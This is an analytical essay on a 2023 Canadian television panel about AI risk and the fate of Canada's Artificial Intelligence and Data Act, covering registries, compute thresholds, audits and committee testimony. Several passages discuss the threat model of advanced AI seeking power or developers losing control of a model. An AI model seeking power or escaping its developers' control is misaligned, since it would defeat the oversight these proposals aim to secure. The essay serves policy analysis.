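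Paikin's approach of passing claims between guests worked well. He asked Hadfield to answer Domingos's point about cancer. She agreed about the benefits but said medical research has rules. Paikin put that to Domingos, who rejected the comparison with medicine. Within two questions, the guests had moved from a vague dispute about speed to the specific question of whether governments can regulate AI as such.

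He handled Hinton in the same way. Hadfield said Hinton was warning that there was too much uncertainty to rush ahead, not claiming to know that there was an existential risk. Hinton's remark in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* supports her: "Nobody really knows what's going to happen." But her version is rather mild. Two days before the panel, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), Christiane Amanpour introduced him as someone who believed the threat might be even more urgent than climate change.

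When Paikin asked Domingos whether Hinton's warning gave him pause, Domingos called Hinton a great researcher but "an anarchist from way back" and "a bit other-worldly". None of this addressed whether Hinton was right, and no one objected.

Paikin put his toughest question to Harris. He quoted a tweet in which LeCun said people could design AI that was both superintelligent and submissive, and asked why Harris assumed that a smarter AI would automatically want to conquer us. Harris had never claimed that, and had already said that nothing was guaranteed. But the blunt question prompted his clearest explanation of power-seeking, which he called an inference, not an assumption. The tweet challenged Harris less than it seemed to, because LeCun was talking about what people could design and Harris about what they would get by default, so both could be right. Paikin would have tested Harris more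 by asking about the evidence.

Next Paikin asked Domingos why he had been smiling. Domingos said he had a hard time taking all this seriously, and that the people most hysterical about AI were the ones furthest from using it in practice. (The transcript also prints a version of this remark at the end of Harris's previous answer, where it reads as Harris's own view. It is probably a misplaced pull quote.)

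The exchange was lively, but Paikin missed the contradiction in it. Harris had just said that concern grew stronger the closer one got to the leading laboratories. Either he or Domingos had to be at least partly wrong, and Hinton, who had only just left Google, was an awkward example for Domingos. Paikin also didn't challenge either man's claim about expert opinion. He could hardly have checked the survey on air, but he could have asked Harris what the other 52% thought.

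Paikin's most useful question was probably the one about the printing press. He said people had to use the press, the steam engine and the internet before they knew what the effects would be, and asked why AI was any different. Harris answered that human intelligence had been the one constant through all those changes, and that with something smarter than us we couldn't predict anything important. Domingos agreed that the uses of AI were unpredictable but thought this was good, because the best uses of earlier inventions had also been surprises. Hadfield said the difference was the speed at which AI could transform whole markets.

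Harris's answer fits poorly with his main argument, because expecting AI to seek power is itself a prediction about systems smarter than us. Nobody asked him about this, but he might have replied that one can expect a chess champion to win without being able to predict the moves.

Paikin gave Harris the last word, although both other guests had rejected the scenario that worried Harris most. Harris didn't return to extinction but said that training the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave governments a way to limit who could build them. He also praised OpenAI for letting outsiders audit its models.

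## What did the guests want governments to do, and what did Canada do?

The May panelists suggested several ideas for governments, including Harris's closing point about cost. Hadfield wanted companies to register their large models. Domingos wanted regulators to run their own AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Canada already had an AI bill before Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but it contained little of what the panelists proposed and never became law.

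### The proposals in May 2023

Hadfield's model registry would be a government body where companies disclose basic facts about their AI models, including their training methods. In the transcript from the Rotman School of Management, she compares it with registering a corporation, which gives the government an address and the name of somebody responsible. Companies would disclose the facts to the government, "not publicly, not on the Internet". She doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that training methods are trade secrets. If a method or a capability later turned out to be dangerous, the government would know which companies to contact.

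She also thought AI needed something like the rules for medicine, where new drugs go through clinical trials before doctors can prescribe them. She wanted to avoid what happened with cars, which had almost no rules at first. She said it took 50 years to build the regulation that now covers them.

Domingos thought drug approval was a terrible model for regulating AI because the approval process leads to deaths. He said governments should regulate particular uses of AI, as they do cars, planes and nuclear plants, but that "regulating AI itself doesn't make sense". He compared it to regulating quantum mechanics or mechanical engineering.

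That works well for a hiring program, where the risk depends on the job the program does, but less well for a large language model, because one company trains it and thousands of others build products on it. If the model will explain how to make a weapon, fixing the model once is easier than regulating every product.

Domingos also argued that nobody knows what real AI will look like, so rules written in advance are almost certain to be wrong. This is a good argument against detailed safety rules but a weak one against a registry, which would help a government learn about the AI it faces. Governments would need much the same information for his own proposal, which was that they should have AI to deal with the AI of companies like Google and Amazon. Hadfield agreed with this proposal and wanted a competitive industry to supply that AI.

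To make AI safer, Domingos would give everybody access to it so that more people could find the bugs. But finding a bug only helps if somebody can fix it. OpenAI can change ChatGPT because it runs on OpenAI's computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Harris's idea depends on the computing power for training the most advanced models staying so expensive that a government has only a few organisations to watch. He called this a source of "counter-proliferation levers", borrowing a term from arms control. He also wanted more outside audits like those OpenAI had allowed, but in the transcript he doesn't say that a law should require them.

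### What AIDA would have done

AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27, whose first two parts dealt with consumer privacy. The government introduced the bill on 16 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), MPs approved it at second reading on 24 April 2023, 17 days before the May panel. However, the bill does not appear in the condensed transcript or in the available descriptions of the show's other AI items. Those descriptions are short and incomplete, so *The Agenda* may well have covered it.

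Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, explain how the original version would have worked. It covered private companies trading across provincial or national borders, and it exempted government institutions. A company had to work out whether its AI was a "high-impact system". If it was, those responsible for it had to:

- find and reduce the risks of harm or discriminatory output, and check that their measures worked;
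- keep records of those measures;
- publish a plain-language description of the system if they offered or operated it;
- tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could demand the records, order an audit at the company's expense if there were grounds to suspect a breach, and order a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that caused serious harm was a separate crime, with a maximum penalty of $25 million or 5% of revenue for a company and nearly five years in prison for an individual.

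However, the bill didn't define a high-impact system. The government would do that later by regulation, so a company couldn't tell from the bill whether the bill's main duties applied to it. The bill also defined harm as harm to an individual, which didn't fit Hadfield's worry about entire financial and social systems well.

On 28 November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the Commons industry committee a long set of amendments. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), his department, proposed to define high-impact systems by their use, in seven classes:

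1. employment decisions;
2. access to services;
3. biometric identification and analysis;
4. moderating and ranking online content;
5. health care and emergency services;
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies;
7. policing.

The amendments also covered general-purpose systems, meaning AI designed for many fields and purposes, such as ChatGPT. Before releasing one, a developer would have to assess the foreseeable harms, test its safeguards and have a qualified third party check the developer's compliance. Developers would also have to make their best efforts to ensure people could recognise AI-generated text, images, audio and video. If a user might mistake any AI system for a person, the operator would have to tell them it was AI.

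| Proposal on the panel | AIDA as introduced | AIDA with the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield: a registry of large models | No | No |
| Domingos: regulate uses, not AI itself | Unclear until the government defined "high-impact" | Partly: seven classes of use, but also rules for all general-purpose systems |
| Domingos: governments run their own AI | No | No |
| Harris: use computing power as a control point | No | No |
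| Harris: outside audits | Only if the minister suspected a breach and ordered one | Yes, before the release of a general-purpose system |

AIDA's disclosure rules were almost the reverse of what Hadfield wanted. Companies would have described their high-impact systems to the public, but the government would have received the records only if it asked for them.

### Harris and Hadfield before the committee

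Harris testified about the bill on 5 December 2023, a week after Champagne's letter. He was more alarming and much more specific than he had been on television in May, when he said that nothing was guaranteed. In his statement, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he said researchers at the leading laboratories talked about near-future AI as a weapon of mass destruction. He expected AIDA to take effect in 2026, and warned that by then ordinary Canadians might have access to tools of that kind. As on television, much of this rested on private conversations at the laboratories, which his listeners could not check.

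He called AIDA better than nothing and asked for three main changes. The first was to forbid training any model above a certain level of computing power until its developer could prove that it lacked certain dangerous capabilities. He also wanted the law to deal with the open release of dangerous models. By his reading of the bill, he could legally train an AI to carry out crippling cyberattacks and then publish it for anyone to download. His position on open release was close to the opposite of Domingos's plan to put AI in everybody's hands.

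Finally, he asked for duties that would apply during research and development, when a spy could steal a model or its developers could lose control of it. But under the government's amendments, a company wouldn't have to show that it complied until it put its system on the market or into use.

Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull said that listening to Harris felt like being in a horror movie, and asked whether computing power really predicted how dangerous an AI would be. Harris answered that it was the best single indicator available, but an imperfect one (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, so he wanted regulators to set the threshold rather than have Parliament write it into the law. He said models trained on biological data would need a lower threshold.

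Jean-François Gagné, an AI strategy adviser, objected that a company could make a model perform like one ten times bigger by spending more computing power when it answers questions. Like Domingos, he preferred to regulate AI by use. Harris replied that a model's basic abilities still depend on the computing power used to train it. Gagné's objection is stronger now, because developers rely heavily on models that reason at length before they answer. A training threshold would still cover the biggest projects, but it could miss a smaller model that uses more computing power per answer.

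Harris also gave the committee an estimate of what the computing power to train GPT-4 cost: $40 million to $150 million, lower than the "hundreds of millions" he had mentioned on television for OpenAI's latest model. The lower estimate doesn't weaken his argument much, since a company that can spend $40 million on training can afford an audit.

Hadfield testified in January 2024 and urged Parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible. On television she had played down the danger of a rogue AI, but she told the committee that large models posed a "potentially catastrophic risk". The examples in her statement on openparliament.ca were still mostly about systems and institutions: financial instability, election interference and threats to national security. She asked for a mandatory registry, either in AIDA or in a separate law, and for a definition of high-impact systems that included harm to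 society as a whole.

She had reservations about some of the amendments. She said the government was giving businesses clarity now by moving detailed requirements into the law itself, but that this would make the rules harder to change later. She preferred temporary guidelines that would protect companies from legal action if they followed them. She also proposed licensing private regulators, building on the idea of a competitive sector that she had mentioned to Paikin.

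### Should Parliament have hurried?

Bengio was the best-known advocate of acting quickly. He told the committee on 5 February 2024 that superhuman AI might be only a few years away, and that an imperfect law was better than no law or a long delay. Even if Parliament passed AIDA, he pointed out, the regulations would take about two more years. He therefore asked for some duties to apply immediately, starting with a registry through which developers of the most capable systems would report their safety measures and test results to the government (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*). A regulator could then use this information to set the requirements for future permits to keep developing and releasing such systems.

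Jennifer Quaid, a law professor who testified alongside Harris, also thought delay was not an option. She said companies would follow their economic interests unless a law made them do otherwise. But she was surprised by how much AIDA relied on criminal enforcement, because a court can't convict a corporation without evidence of who decided what. She said the law would be "window decoration" if companies didn't have to reveal this.

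Others wanted Parliament to slow down. *Federal legislation to protect Canadians against AI harms could stifle innovation* (Lowey, 2024) reports on a webinar where the lawyer Michael Fekete said the government had held no consultations before introducing AIDA. Business groups called the bill too vague. Civil society groups complained that the later consultations had favoured industry. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Jim Balsillie of the Centre for Digital Rights said the government also hadn't consulted First Nations, who would challenge the law in court.

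The complaint about vagueness was fair. A later witness told a House of Commons committee that the most recent version contained at least 70 references to future regulations in 20 pages. But the amendments meant to fix this drew new complaints. Fekete said they had made a bare framework much more prescriptive, and that it covered far more systems than the European Union's AI Act. Rachel Curran of Meta had also told MPs, according to openparliament.ca, that AIDA went well beyond the European proposal in several respects.

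Some of the fears about cost went beyond what the text required. Melika Carroll of the Toronto AI company Cohere said that every change to a model would require some kind of third-party audit. Under the amendments, an altered general-purpose system counted as a new one only if the change affected things like its risks, its safeguards or the accuracy of its public description. That test is still broad, and developers update their models constantly, so Carroll had good reason to want a clearer one.

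Conservative MP Rick Perkins worried about a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Its software wasn't designed for many fields, so it wouldn't have counted as a general-purpose system, and sorting shellfish wasn't one of the seven high-impact uses.

Fekete also argued that the urgency was unwarranted because AI had caused no catastrophe in the two years since the government introduced AIDA. This is a weak answer to Bengio, who worried about systems that didn't exist yet. Fekete was more persuasive when he said any rules for extreme risks should target the most advanced systems. Bengio's registry did roughly that, and it would not have applied to the scallop company. Parliament could have passed it separately and taken longer over the rest.

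The committee did neither. It held 34 meetings on Bill C-27, the last on 26 September 2024. The bill was still before the committee on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued and the bill died.

### The Agenda's other coverage of AI in Canada

While the committee was working on the bill, *The Agenda* ran several items on national AI policy. One, on Ontario's AI sector, looked at the policies, infrastructure and people that TVO said had made the province a top destination for research, investment and talent. Another, "Is Canada Falling Behind in AI?", covered the federal government's announcement of a $2.4 billion investment in AI, according to a listing on iVoox's *How Ontario's AI Sector Performs on Global Stage*. Marcus also returned for an item called "Has AI Hit a Wall?", according to the same listing. None of these descriptions includes the host's name.

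GoTranscript's *AI at Borders* (2024) reproduces most of the interview with Petra Molnar but doesn't name the interviewer. Molnar said that documents she and colleagues found in 2018 showed the Canadian government was using algorithms to help sort visa applications. Officials had also tested DNA collection at the Canada–US border. She has filed many requests for government records but still can't get a full picture of what border agencies use.

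The interviewer pressed Molnar on security, asking whether it would have been worth using a lie detector on a man in Quebec who was suspected of planning an attack in New York. She answered that AI lie detectors don't work. She thought governments should ban some tools outright, including these detectors and robot dogs at the border, and she wanted the people who cross borders to have a say in the rules.

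AIDA wouldn't have helped her much. It exempted government institutions, so it wouldn't have covered a visa algorithm the government built and ran itself. Champagne's department said that a separate federal directive on automated decisions already covered such systems, and that AIDA would still apply to high-impact systems private companies sold for public use. But the directive is the government's policy for its own departments, and Molnar had complained that too few people outside government could see what it was doing.

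### After AIDA

Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, and said the next month that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. On 9 March 2026 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began a new study of AI. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*, the first witnesses included David Duvenaud, a computer scientist; Teresa Scassa, a specialist in information law; and Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada. The committee's *Evidence, Number 041* (2026) shows that the study was still under way on 1 June, almost four years after the government introduced AIDA. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman also appeared, and published his evidence as *AI Regulation in Canada* (2026).

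Other governments have done more with the panel's ideas. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that combined versions of Hadfield's and Harris's proposals. It required companies training a model above a set level of computing power to report their safety test results to the American government. Harris recommended this approach to the committee. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also has a computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission.

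Domingos preferred to regulate uses of AI. The British government took a similar approach when it asked existing regulators to write rules for AI in their own fields. Fekete presented this as a model for Canada.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would create a federal registry of the largest AI developers and make them disclose their ultimate owners. Unlike Hadfield's proposed registry, it would list companies instead of models and be open to the public. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal.

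Outside audits have spread without a general law to require them. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that progress at the American laboratory Anthropic has doubled in speed, though it was assessing the pace of research, not the power-seeking that Harris wanted auditors to look for. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for access or income may hesitate to criticise it. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.
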